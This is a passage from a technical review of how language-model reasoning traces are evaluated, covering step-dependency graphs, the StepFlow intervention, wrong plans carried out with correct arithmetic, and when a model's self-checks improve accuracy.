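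This is good evidence that sentence 13 affected the answer, but weaker evidence that structure matters more than content, because the replacement sentences differ in content. A replacement could also be a plan, such as checking that five times four is 20, and still lead to the wrong answer. The sequence of step types would then be the same, and only the plan's content would differ. The finding is better read as showing that the content of plans and doubts has more influence than the content of calculations.

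Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the model. Some of its attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, focus on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average correlation was only 0.22. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace also affects this measure.

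A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with text resampled from the model itself. It also points out that a model may write a removed step again, so an experiment that deletes a step once can underestimate the step's importance.

### Strengthening the links between steps

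Researchers can also change how much a model draws on its earlier steps without changing the text of those steps. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) first measured how strongly each step influences later ones. When a model was going to answer incorrectly, its early layers focused on the current step and gave little weight to the question. Its later layers stopped drawing on the reasoning sooner, so the final write-up relied mainly on itself and the last few steps.

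Their method, StepFlow, counteracts both patterns without retraining the model. In the first quarter of the layers, it sets a minimum share of attention for the question while the model reasons, and for the reasoning while the model writes up its answer. In the last quarter, it carries a little of each step into the next:

h′ = h + 0.06 m

Here h is the model's internal state at the first token of the new step, and m is an average of internal states from the previous step.

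StepFlow raised a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.9% to 66.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on AIME 2024. It also raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 70.0% to 79.5%. It used about a third more computation. Spending the same extra computation on longer traces raised the DeepSeek model's average on the two AIME exams from 63.8% to 65.0%, compared with 70.6% for StepFlow.

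One control suggests that the placement of step boundaries matters. When Xu and colleagues placed the boundaries at random, three models gained 0.4 to 1.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 2.4 to 5.2 points with the real boundaries. These differences are close to the margin of error, but they go the same way for all three models.

The researchers also sorted the AIME errors that StepFlow had repaired.

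| Type of error | DeepSeek distilled, 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Result not carried forward correctly | 38% | 30% |
| Forgotten premise | 34% | 42% |
| Skipped step | 18% | 14% |
| Wrong concept or approach | 10% | 14% |

In one trace, the model correctly derived the terms −468 sin θ and 36 sin θ, but left out the second when adding them and answered 593. With StepFlow, it got −432 sin θ and the right answer, 540.

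Xu and colleagues argue that StepFlow repairs errors of flow selectively. The share of repairs for each error type can't establish this alone, because they don't report how common each type was among all the errors. If most errors were lost results or forgotten premises, a general improvement would give similar shares. Their count of 60 repaired problems is also doubtful, because 60 is the total number of problems on the two exams. So is one of the repairs they print, from GPQA, because the trace reaches 0.83 but ends with the option for 0.75.

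StepFlow rarely fixes a wrong approach, and it can make a false premise more persistent. In one problem, the model dropped an absolute value, and StepFlow carried the resulting false constraint forward more reliably. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the patterns they measured and the improvement "suggestive rather than formally proved".

### What each intervention holds fixed

| Intervention | What it changes | Is content held fixed? |
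|---|---|---|
| Choosing the trace with the fewest failed steps | Which existing trace supplies the answer | No |
| Removing a failed branch | The branch and every statement in it | No |
| Rewarding TRACE scores | The model, and so everything it writes | No |
| Resampling a sentence | Its meaning, and sometimes its type | No |
| StepFlow | How much later steps draw on earlier ones | Only in the text already written |

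StepFlow comes closest to changing structure alone. It keeps the existing text and changes only that text's influence on the next step. But the model then writes different text, and many of the repairs work by getting a correct number or premise to the step that depends on it. So the links between steps seem to matter because of the content they carry.

To isolate the effect of structure, researchers could add dead ends that contain only true statements to a written trace. In the salt-marsh problem, they could insert the fact that each estuary has 2 walruses, followed by a remark that this doesn't help, before returning to the manatees. That would raise the failed-step fraction from 0 to 1/6 without adding an error. For comparison, they could include the same fact without treating it as a failed attempt, or add a dead end with a false number. The problems would have to be hard enough that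 the model can't solve them reliably without its trace. If accuracy were lower with the true dead end than with the same fact mentioned in passing, that would be evidence that abandoning a branch is harmful in itself. If only the false dead end lowered accuracy, content would be the better explanation.

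## Errors of meaning that structure does not show

A trace can be well organised and still be wrong. In the salt-marsh problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, and the number of manatees per marsh is 3 more than that. If a model misreads "3 more than" as "3 times", then, working modulo 23, it gets 3 × 18 = 8 manatees per marsh, 8 salivary glands per manatee, 8 + 18 = 3 organs per manatee and 8 × 3 = 1 organ per marsh. The right answer is 14. Every equation is true, and each step uses the same earlier steps as in the correct trace, so the two dependency graphs are identical.

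A false product or a false fact can also leave the graph unchanged. A method that receives only the graph has to give both traces the same score, which limits even the best possible method. If a share p(G) of the traces with graph G have right answers, the method can do no better than predict the more common outcome for each graph, so

accuracy ≤ average of max(p(G), 1 − p(G))

over all traces. If 70% of the traces with some graph are right, no such method can be more than 70% accurate on them. Long traces rarely share exactly the same graph, however, so this bound does not tell us how much a graph reveals about truth in practice.

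### A direct test on single steps

Banfi and colleagues tested this with the step-labelling network mentioned earlier, which receives only the graph. GPT-5 Mini labelled each step as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, and separately as correct, partly false or false. A false step contained an error, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. The network had to predict these labels.

| Type of step | Share the network identified |
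|---|---|
| Relevant | 65.2% |
| Redundant | 66.5% |
| Partly false | 7.0% |
| False | 7.9% |

They conclude that the graph can show redundancy, because it is a relation between a step and its neighbours, but not falsehood, which is a fault of meaning within one step. This fits the salt-marsh example, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. Almost every step was either relevant or redundant, so guessing would find about half of the redundant ones. Guessing among the three truth labels would find a third of the false steps, so a score of 7.9% means the network hardly ever predicted "false".

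A classifier can learn to ignore false steps simply because they are rare. The same network identified none of the irrelevant steps, which made up less than 1% of the total, though irrelevance is surely as structural as redundancy. The test therefore shows that this network is useless for finding false steps, but it doesn't measure how much information the graph carries about whether steps are true. The AUC would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on how common false steps are.

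One result suggests that the graph contains some information about which steps are true. When Banfi and colleagues reordered the steps so that each came after its prerequisites, they sometimes had to ignore a prerequisite. This happened about 7% more often at false steps than at correct ones, which they interpret as a sign that the model skipped necessary work. But a prerequisite has to be ignored only where merging repeated steps has created a loop, so the measure may reflect repetition more than skipped work.

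They recommend combining the graph with other signals, such as the model's uncertainty. In their best-of-five test, this combination raised accuracy from 54.5% to 56.1%. The two signals were only weakly correlated (−0.16), so using both could correct some of the errors that come from using one alone. But if accuracy was measured only on the held-out questions, the gain is about three questions. Uncertainty is also a poor substitute for checking meaning, because a model can assign high confidence to a false statement.

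### Right answers after invalid traces

Checking final answers also misses many errors of meaning. Puduppully and colleagues audited the iGSM model they had trained only on valid traces, using 4,096 problems at each length. They separated faults that a program can find in the trace itself, such as an undefined symbol or a false equation, from faults it can find only by comparing the trace with the problem.

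| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Right answers with invalid traces | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| – fault visible in the trace itself | 1 | 56 | 366 |
| – fault visible only against the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the right answers had invalid traces, and 51.2% of those traces passed every check that a program can make without access to the problem. None of the invalid traces in the table failed because of an arithmetic error, so checking the arithmetic, the easiest test to automate, would have caught none of them. In 377 of the 384 cases, a step used the wrong inputs.

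The answers were still correct despite these mistakes, for several reasons. In 234 of the 377 cases, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In another 20, the wrong value affected the steps leading to the answer but did not change the answer itself. For example, one trace gave a wildlife park 15 animals instead of 6. The problem defined the next quantity as 5 more than this number, and the answer as 9 times the difference between the two. The difference is 5 whatever the number of animals, so the answer was right.

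These coincidences are much more likely in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because there are only 23 possible values and zeros are common. Some of the substitutions may also be sound, like A for Q in the salt-marsh trace. The 31.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often other models reach right answers through bad reasoning. The increase with length is more informative, and it was not limited to one training run. In a second run, about 32% of the right answers at 23 operations also came after invalid traces, and training for twice as long reduced the figure only to 29%.

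The opposite failure also occurred at 23 operations, where 109 traces passed the comparison with the problem but gave wrong answers. The cause is clearest in a shorter example. An anteater area holds 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none and 1 lizard with 8, so the total is 2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20 bones. The model swapped the bone counts of the crocodiles and the lizard and got 2 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 68, which is 22 modulo 23.

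The wrong sum uses the same six quantities as the right one, so even a program given the correct graph accepts it, although the final answer reveals the error. At 20 operations, 124 of the 132 valid traces with wrong answers contained this kind of mistake.

### A wrong plan carried out correctly

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, looked for such errors in ordinary word problems from GSM8K. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. She makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, wrote:

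16 × 3 = 48
48 − 3 = 45
45 − 4 = 41
2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are true, and the trace uses every number in the question. Each step uses only given numbers and earlier results, and the last one computes an amount of money, as the question requires. The trace's only fault is that it solves a different problem, in which Janet has 16 ducks that each lay three eggs a day.

This type of failure was common. Of 1,068 failed traces, Hegde's rules classified 23.8% as wrong plans with correct arithmetic and another 23.7% as misread questions, compared with 12.7% as calculation errors within a good plan. In 67.1% of failures, the trace contained no false equation. That figure also includes traces that left out a necessary step, never addressed the question or stopped too early.

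LLaMA-2-7B-chat is old and weak. It solved only 27.8% of the GSM8K test questions on its first attempt, while the seven newer models that Kim and Yang tested solved 95% to 99% of a sample from the same benchmark. The two-thirds share may be quite different for current models, as Hegde acknowledges. But stronger models can also make this type of error, by misunderstanding a problem and then calculating correctly.

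A wrong plan can be an error of structure or of content. The duck trace has a step that the correct solution lacks, so its graph is a chain of four calculations instead of three. By the definitions used here, that is at least partly an error of structure. Misreading "3 more than" as "3 times" is an error of content, because it changes an operation but no arrows. Both are wrong plans carried out correctly, and neither produces a graph that looks wrong, because even the duck trace's four steps form an orderly chain.

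For someone evaluating a trace, whether the fault is visible without the problem therefore matters more than whether a wrong plan counts as structure or content. Checking the steps one at a time doesn't help much either. Hegde built a detector that combined statistics about the trace's wording with four other signals: the share of true equations, the overlap between the numbers in the trace and the question, whether the trace computes the quantity asked for, and whether each step uses only given or derived values. Two of these signals compare the trace with the question, but only superficially.

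The detector's AUC for finding wrong answers was 74%, but it flagged wrong-plan traces less often (12%) than correct ones (18.3%). It gave the duck trace a 58% probability of being wrong, below the 68% threshold for flagging.

### Testing the plan on a changed question

Hegde then tried a test that needs no answer key or second model. A program turns the trace into a formula, changes one number in the question and computes the formula's new answer. The model answers the changed question from scratch. If the two answers agree, that supports the trace.

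With the price raised from $2 to $5, the duck trace predicts an answer of 5 × 41 = 205. The model answered 450, so the test counted against the trace. Both numbers are wrong, since Janet would make $45.

The test could be applied to 847 of the 1,319 questions in the test set. The first answer was right for 31.6% of these 847 questions, and for 60.6% of the ones where the test supported the trace. The test counted against 81.4% of the traces with wrong plans or misread questions, most of which the detector had missed. But it also counted against 45.5% of the correct traces, mainly because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly.

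A stronger model should cause fewer of these false alarms, but the test can't expose a mistake that the model repeats. If LLaMA had multiplied the eggs by three again, its answer would have matched the prediction, and the test would have supported a wrong trace. The test missed 40 of the 180 traces with wrong plans. It might miss more if a model's errors were rarer but more consistent.

Finding errors also did little to correct them. Suppose the model tries again whenever the detector flags a trace, and the second answer replaces the first. If R is the share of wrong answers that this repairs and D is the share of right answers that it spoils, the number of right answers increases only if

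share of flagged answers that are wrong > D / (R + D)

Hegde measured R = 12.3% and D = 74.6%, so at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong for the procedure to break even. The actual share was 87.6%, and the procedure added eight correct answers across 1,319 questions.

### False facts in medical traces

In medicine, reasoning steps contain facts that a program cannot verify. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* therefore used the language model Kimi-K2.6 to judge each step separately, giving it the question and the correct answer. The student, Qwen3-8B, was trained on a DeepSeek model's traces. After this training, the share of wrong steps over all 1,273 questions rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, while majority-vote accuracy improved from 74.7% to 84.4%. As reported earlier, the share of wrong steps also rose on questions answered correctly both before and after training, from 22.1%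 to 37.5%.

The organisation of the traces changed much less. The average trace shortened from 8.8 steps to 7.0. The share of steps exploring possible diagnoses fell from 26.0% to 23.8%, and the share that backtracked rose from 6.8% to 8.2%. A reader could not tell from these changes that the facts had become so much less reliable. Hedging and confidence would not have revealed it either, because hedging words were about as common as before and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

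The exact error rates depend on the judge. GLM-4-32B, which left most steps unclassified, found errors in 9.7% of the rest before training and 17.3% after. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them estimated 27.4% before and 40.7% after, with 2.4% for the teacher. That sample is too small to establish the increase by itself, but the direction of the change matches the other results.

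The effect may be mostly limited to subjects where a short answer leaves most of the explanation untested. For example, a trace can reach the right diagnosis but give a false reason for rejecting another. On ARC-Challenge, whose science questions need only brief explanations, the share of wrong steps fell from 9.2% to 8.6% after similar training.

The judge saw each step in isolation, so it could not tell whether a true statement followed from the earlier ones or whether the trace had left out a necessary step. A graph is better suited to detecting those faults.

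### When right and wrong traces have the same form

Abductive reasoning means finding the most plausible explanation of some evidence, as in diagnosis. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 datasets of such tasks, from medical cases to detective stories. A language model scored the traces of Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-Luna on several measures, each from 0 to 1.

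| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons from evidence towards an explanation | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| How far into the trace the model commits to an explanation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the observations used | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness in comparing explanations | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Variety of explanations | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Share of helpful steps | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The first two measures describe the form of the trace and are almost the same for right and wrong answers. The largest gap is in helpful steps, but the scoring model could see the correct answer when it judged helpfulness, so this measure partly reflects whether the answer was right. The differences in how traces use observations and compare explanations are more informative. A trace that ignores a symptom may have the same structure as one that accounts for it, so detecting the omission requires reading the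 case.

These averages hide some structural differences. When Salimi and colleagues compared right and wrong traces from the same dataset point by point, the wrong ones branched and backtracked more around the middle. Unresolved contradictions were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, which made them the earliest sign of failure. A contradiction is a relation between steps, but it depends on what the steps say. The comparison did not match traces by question, so harder questions may account for some of these differences. The researchers also checked only samples of the scoring model's judgements.

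A score based on the roles of sentences has the same limits. Kim and Yang list two kinds of error in their TRACE score. Fluent arguments score high even if they start from a false premise, contain a miscalculation or misread the question. The duck trace, with four plain calculations and no sign of doubt, is an example. Hesitant or badly organised traces score low even if they reach the right answer, perhaps by a lucky guess or from memory.

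A low score for a lucky guess is a mistake if the score is meant to predict whether the answer is right, but it is deserved if the score is meant to judge the reasoning. A high score for reasoning from a false premise is wrong in both cases. In each of six subject areas, right answers scored higher on average than wrong ones, but only by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Combining the graph, the steps and the answer

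The audit by Puduppully and colleagues lets readers calculate how much each check adds. The table gives the results of four tests on their 4,096 problems with 23 operations.

| Test | Traces accepted | Share with a right answer and a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 2,376 | 68% |
| Final answer and checks on the trace alone | 2,010 | 81% |
| Comparison with the problem | 1,735 | 94% |
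| Final answer and comparison with the problem | 1,626 | 100% |

The last figure is 100% by definition, but it doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A step could multiply where it should add, which the program would accept, and a later multiplication by zero could then erase the error. A full evaluation would check the operations as well as the inputs.

No generator supplies the correct graph for ordinary prose. An evaluator could have a person or another model read the problem, list its quantities, and write down how each one depends on the others. They should do this before seeing the trace. Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong solution in the prompt biases a model's next attempt towards it, and a checker who starts from "16 × 3 = 48" might likewise accept the misreading behind it. The evaluator can then compare the trace with this plan, and check each step's facts and calculations in the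 context of the earlier steps.

The trace's graph can reduce the work of checking by showing which steps the answer depends on, so that the evaluator checks those first. In the salt-marsh problem, an error about the walruses would not affect the answer. But a doctor who reads a medical trace might act on a false statement about a rejected diagnosis, so every statement in such a trace needs checking, including those the answer does not depend on.

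The final answer needs a separate check whenever an answer key exists, because that check can expose errors that a comparison of inputs misses, such as the mispaired bones. Without a key, the evaluator could solve the problem a second way or use Hegde's changed questions. Agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a key, since the same misreading can produce the same wrong answer twice.

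## When a model checks its work, and what counting the checks misses

A model can check a result before using it, after using it, or only once it has a full answer. Suppose a model mistakenly writes in the second step of the salt-marsh problem that there are 3 + 18 = 20 manatees per marsh. If it checks the sum immediately, it has to correct only one number. If it first works out the organs per manatee, it has to redo three steps (A, Q and m). If it waits until it has an answer, which would be 1 instead of 14, it has to redo four steps.

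The correction could be the same sentence each time, such as "3 + 18 is 21, not 20", so a score that counts checks would be the same for all three traces. But a late correction takes more work and leaves more places where the model can fail to replace a wrong number.

### Which measures keep the timing

An evaluator needs both the order of the steps and the dependency arrows between them to tell whether a check came before or after the model used a result. A sequence of step types doesn't show which result each check examines. A dependency graph without positions does, but it doesn't show when the check happened, because a check that confirms A has arrows from w and A and usually none leading out, wherever it occurs in the trace.

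Feng and colleagues' review share and failed-step fraction are proportions of the whole trace, so they don't record when reviews or failed steps occur. A trace with a review after every step can have the same review share as one with all its reviews at the end. Kim and Yang's TRACE score uses the roles of sentences and the moves between neighbouring ones, but not how far into the trace they occur.

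Lee and colleagues compare models by counting triples, each made up of a step's type, the type of arrow leaving it and the type of step it reaches. A triple can show that the model decided to check a derivation, but not when in the trace it did so. Triples do help identify a second route to an answer, which is usually marked by an arrow of support between two conclusions. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are nearly identical on this measure, with a divergence of 0.010, compared with 0.083 for two models not trained to write long traces. The two reasoning models may still check their work at different points.

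Two methods also record where checks occur. The trees of Jiang and colleagues label each check and place it by the stage of the solution it returns to, and the running token count shows roughly when it came. Banfi and colleagues give their classifier each step's position, and relative position accounted for 54.9% of feature importance in correct traces and 22.8% in incorrect ones. However, merging repeated steps can hide a late recheck that restates an early result, because the graph no longer shows that the model returned to it. Their figure of 6.6% for verification and exploration counts merged repeats in the same way wherever they occurred.

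### An invented example

In an invented example, a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Without checks, the chance of a right answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Suppose the model checks each step before going on and fixes 60% of its errors. The error rate per step falls to 2%, and the chance of a right answer rises to 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

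Now suppose the model instead makes ten checks after it has an answer. Together they catch 60% of wrong answers, and the model then makes one fresh attempt without checking it. The chance of a right answer is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74

| When the model checks | Number of checks | Right answers | Steps redone per problem, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| After each step | 10 | 82% | 0.3 |
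| After the answer | 10 | 74% | 2.4 |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, which would lower the 74%. Errors can also share a cause, such as a misreading that the check repeats, which would lower the 82%.

It also assumes no false alarms, and the ranking depends on this. Suppose each check after a step also replaces 2% of right results with wrong ones. The chance of a right answer falls to 67%, because ten checks can each introduce an error. If the checks after the answer spoil 2% of right answers, the chance falls only to 73%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two methods are about equal.

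In the example, late checking gives a 74% chance of a right answer rather than 82%, largely because the model starts again after finding an error instead of repairing it. If ten late checks each examined one step, fixed 60% of the errors, and led the model to recalculate everything that depended on the corrected steps, the chance would again be 82%.

The example is also a reason not to judge checks by how often they find an error. The checks made after each step raise accuracy by 22 points, although only 3% of them find an error. The other 97% confirm the result or miss an error.

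### How good a check has to be

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when checking helps despite false alarms. They are a different team from the one that wrote *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. In their simplified problem, the model checks each step immediately, discards any step that fails, and tries again as many times as it needs.

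Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right. The check has two error rates: e₋ is the share of right steps that it rejects, and e₊ is the share of wrong steps that it accepts. A step that passes is then right with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is higher than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1. A check that passes steps at random accepts right and wrong ones equally often, so its error rates add up to 1 and it changes nothing. Any check better than chance therefore helps, even if weak.

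In the invented example, μ is 0.95, e₊ is 0.4 and e₋ is 0. The formula gives 81% for ten steps, slightly below the earlier 82% because a replacement step can also be wrong. If the check also rejected half of the correct steps, the error rates would add to 0.9 and accuracy would be 66%, still above the 60% without checks.

The price is extra work. For n steps, the model needs on average

n / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

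attempts. That is about 10 attempts without false alarms and 20 when the check rejects half of the right steps. A model with a limit on its length could run out of room before it finished. Yu and colleagues also found that the limit on false alarms becomes stricter if a rejected attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed.

Their theory also covers errors the model discovers late. On long enough problems, going back to an earlier step after several rejections in a row works better than retrying only the current step, provided the model rejects steps more often after an unnoticed error than on a correct path and allows enough attempts before going back. Tests on transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters are consistent with this. Going back helped on Sudoku, where a wrong entry eventually breaks a visible rule, but not on multiplication, where a wrong intermediate sum looks like any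 other number and the model can detect it only by recalculating.

A model can check its work more often without checking it better. When Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their multiplication models, the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. In a version where checks were optional, reinforcement learning made them much more frequent if the models sampled their attempts with enough randomness. Counting the checks would show that increase, but not whether the models had become better at finding errors.

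### Checks during a derivation

Lee and colleagues' ReasoningFlow scheme lets researchers study checks on individual results in real traces. It has eight types of step and fourteen types of arrow between steps. A "verify" arrow runs from a result to the plan to check it, and an "attack" arrow runs from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

Four people annotated 31 traces, with two people on each trace, and agreed closely (0.89 for steps and 0.92 for arrows, where 1 is perfect). Language models then annotated 1,260 traces from five models on mathematics, science and debating questions. The automatic arrows matched the human ones less well, with an F1 of 0.65. In a second test, where the researchers edited the automatic arrows instead of drawing their own, the F1 was 0.87.

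Lee and colleagues distinguish global verification, in which the model reviews a finished solution, from local verification, in which it flags an intermediate result as possibly wrong and resolves the question within a few steps. Traces averaged 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global ones. In one chemistry trace, the model gave the weight of part of a molecule as 16 + 13 = 31, flagged it as possibly wrong, and changed it to 16 + 29 = 45 before choosing an answer.

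Lee and colleagues then looked at local checks that ended in an explicit correction. They found that 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements were also more likely to help derive a correct final answer (20% against 5%). They conclude that local checks steer the reasoning towards the right answer.

The rise from 64% to 84% is good evidence that corrections improve steps on average. But nearly two-thirds of the "corrected" steps were already right, at least according to the language model that judged them. Some of these corrections may only restate a step more precisely, and others may be false alarms. Because the figures give only the net improvement, they don't show how many right steps the models made wrong.

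The comparison of 20% with 5% is weaker evidence. Once a model has replaced a result, it will build on the new version, so the old one will rarely lead to the answer even if it was right. A fairer comparison would match each corrected error with a similar error that the model left alone or corrected later.

Counting checks also discards their verdicts, which are informative. In mathematics and science traces from the three reasoning models, steps that the model went on to endorse were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% for steps it criticised. Two traces with ten checks each could therefore differ greatly in quality if one contained ten endorsements and the other ten criticisms.

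Another result limits how far the invented example applies to long traces. Of the false steps in the reasoning models' traces, 14.4% contributed to a wrong final answer, 79.6% had no connection to the answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work, and 6.0% fed into an answer that was right anyway. Checking a step the model never uses again can't improve the answer, however early the check comes.

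### Suppressing the rechecks

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often checks change anything. GPT-5 labeled the steps of traces from four models on competition mathematics. Reflective steps, in which the model reflects on its own reasoning, often made up a third or more of the total. These were either rethinking, where the model changes its approach, or rechecking, where it tests a result it already has. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

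The models also reflected most on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME sets. How often a model checks its work is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a problem needs.

Next, the researchers tried to stop the rechecks. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. In a selective version, the program first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of about 10,000 and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, with the reduction in length in brackets.

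| Model | No intervention | All detected rechecks | Selected rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (11.4% shorter) | 81.4% (8.6% shorter) |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (11.0% shorter) | 65.8% (7.8% shorter) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (12.7% shorter) | 83.5% (8.9% shorter) |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rechecks helped somewhat even though most of them changed nothing. Selective suppression kept accuracy about the same. Its half-point gains for two models are too small to count as improvements, especially since the published averages do not equal the plain means of the five benchmark scores. The plain means are similar, with full suppression lowering accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 points and selective suppression changing it by between −0.8 and +0.9 points.

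The experiment may underestimate the value of checking because the suppression was incomplete. Models sometimes restarted the check despite the inserted sentence. To avoid a loop, the program also stopped scanning for rechecks for three steps after each intervention.

The share of rechecks that confirm the earlier result also seems to depend on the problems. In the collection used to guide selective suppression, which came from older competition problems, only about 70% of the rechecks were unnecessary. Long and colleagues do not explain why this is so far below 85% to 95%.

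### Checks after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied only what a model does after it produces an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human readers accepted 94% of a sample of its markings. The researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

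More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure includes both confirmations of right answers, which do no harm beyond the extra computation, and confirmations of wrong answers, which are failed checks. On an easy benchmark, most first answers are right, so even a perfect checker would mostly confirm them. The gain in accuracy is therefore the better measure of what the reflections achieved.

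Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found an answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the traces became 29.9% shorter. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on AIME 2025. When a second classifier let the model continue to a third answer on some problems, average accuracy was 81.8% and the traces were 24.5% shorter than the full ones. Late checks therefore matter more on hard problems than their rarity suggests, although the detector may also have stopped some traces before the model had a real answer.

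A model may test many intermediate results before it reaches its first answer, so the success of first answers is not evidence against verification in general. The local checks that Lee and colleagues describe could even explain part of that success, but Kang and colleagues did not separate those checks from the rest of the work before the first answer.

In *FoE*, a newer study with a harsher conclusion, Jiang, Dong and colleagues report that the first solution tends to be the best and that later alternatives can do harm. They suggest that errors accumulate as a model continues to reason.

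Models may also check their work for reasons unrelated to any error. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) links excessive reflection to a preliminary guess that the model forms on seeing the question, before any systematic reasoning. When its reasoning then points to a different answer, the model tends to reflect too much. If the guess is wrong and the reasoning is right, the trace will tend to contain many checks but no error to correct.

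### Late checks in training data

Late checks have a different effect in training. Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut copies of them at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained student models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Students trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.

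The late part of a teacher's trace thus improved the early part of the student's. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated solutions show the student more ways to solve a problem, so the student may be learning from the mathematics in the checks rather than from the habit of checking. The shortest version of the set also had more problems than the longest, 6,754 compared with 3,405.

Training student models on more examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting their own answers. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training problems whose trace turned a wrong answer into a right one from 0% to 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's chance of correcting a wrong answer stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for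 a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

To find where checks fall in long training traces, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* sampled 30 traces of more than 300 steps from each of two datasets. Three language models labelled the first 12 steps of each trace, 12 random steps from the middle and the last 12, and a label counted if at least two models agreed.

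| Dataset | Checks among the first steps | Checks among the middle steps | Checks among the last steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 2% | 7% | 13% |

Checks are most frequent near the end, but most of them are in the middle because the middle is much longer. In a 400-step trace from s1K-1.1, the middle region has 200 steps. At a rate of 9%, those steps would include about 18 checks, compared with one or two among the last 12.

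Student models didn't need this middle region in their training data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 73.5% on three benchmarks after training on complete traces from s1K-1.1, and 75.2% after training on only the first and last 100 steps of each trace. Training on the last part alone gave 71.8%. The cut removed deductions (54% of the middle steps) and abandoned attempts as well as checks, so these results don't show that the middle checks are useless. They also don't show whether a model can skip its own checks when solving a new problem, because they only measure what a student learns from traces.

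### Evidence about timing itself

None of these experiments moves a check to a different place while keeping its content the same. Lee and colleagues observe checks where models happen to make them. Long and colleagues remove text, as do Kang and colleagues, but the two interventions differ. Stopping at the first answer removes new approaches as well as rechecks, while suppressing rechecks affects those both before and after the first answer.

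The claim that early checks do more good than late ones is therefore an inference. It fits Liao and colleagues' finding that a flawed opening is hard to recover from, and the fact that reflection after an answer seldom changes that answer. But the accuracy lost when text is removed does not clearly support it. With Qwen3-8B, suppressing rechecks throughout the trace and stopping at the first answer both lowered accuracy by roughly one point for every tenth of the text removed. The two studies had different starting scores and trace lengths, so the comparison is rough.

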